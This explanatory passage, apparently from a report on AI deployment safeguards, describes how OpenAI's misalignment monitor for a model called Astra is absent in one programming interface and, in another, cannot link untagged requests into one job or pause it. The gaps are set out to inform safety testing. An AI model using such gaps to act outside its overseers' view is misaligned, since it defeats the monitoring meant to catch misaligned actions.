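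Safeguards can also depend on the configuration. For Astra, OpenAI runs a monitor that watches for misaligned actions and can pause a conversation. OpenAI does not use it in one programming interface because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. In another interface, some requests carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor can examine and flag each one but cannot link them into a single job or pause that job automatically. Two customers can therefore run the same model on the same task with different protection, and testing the full set of safeguards in one interface does not show how well they work in another.
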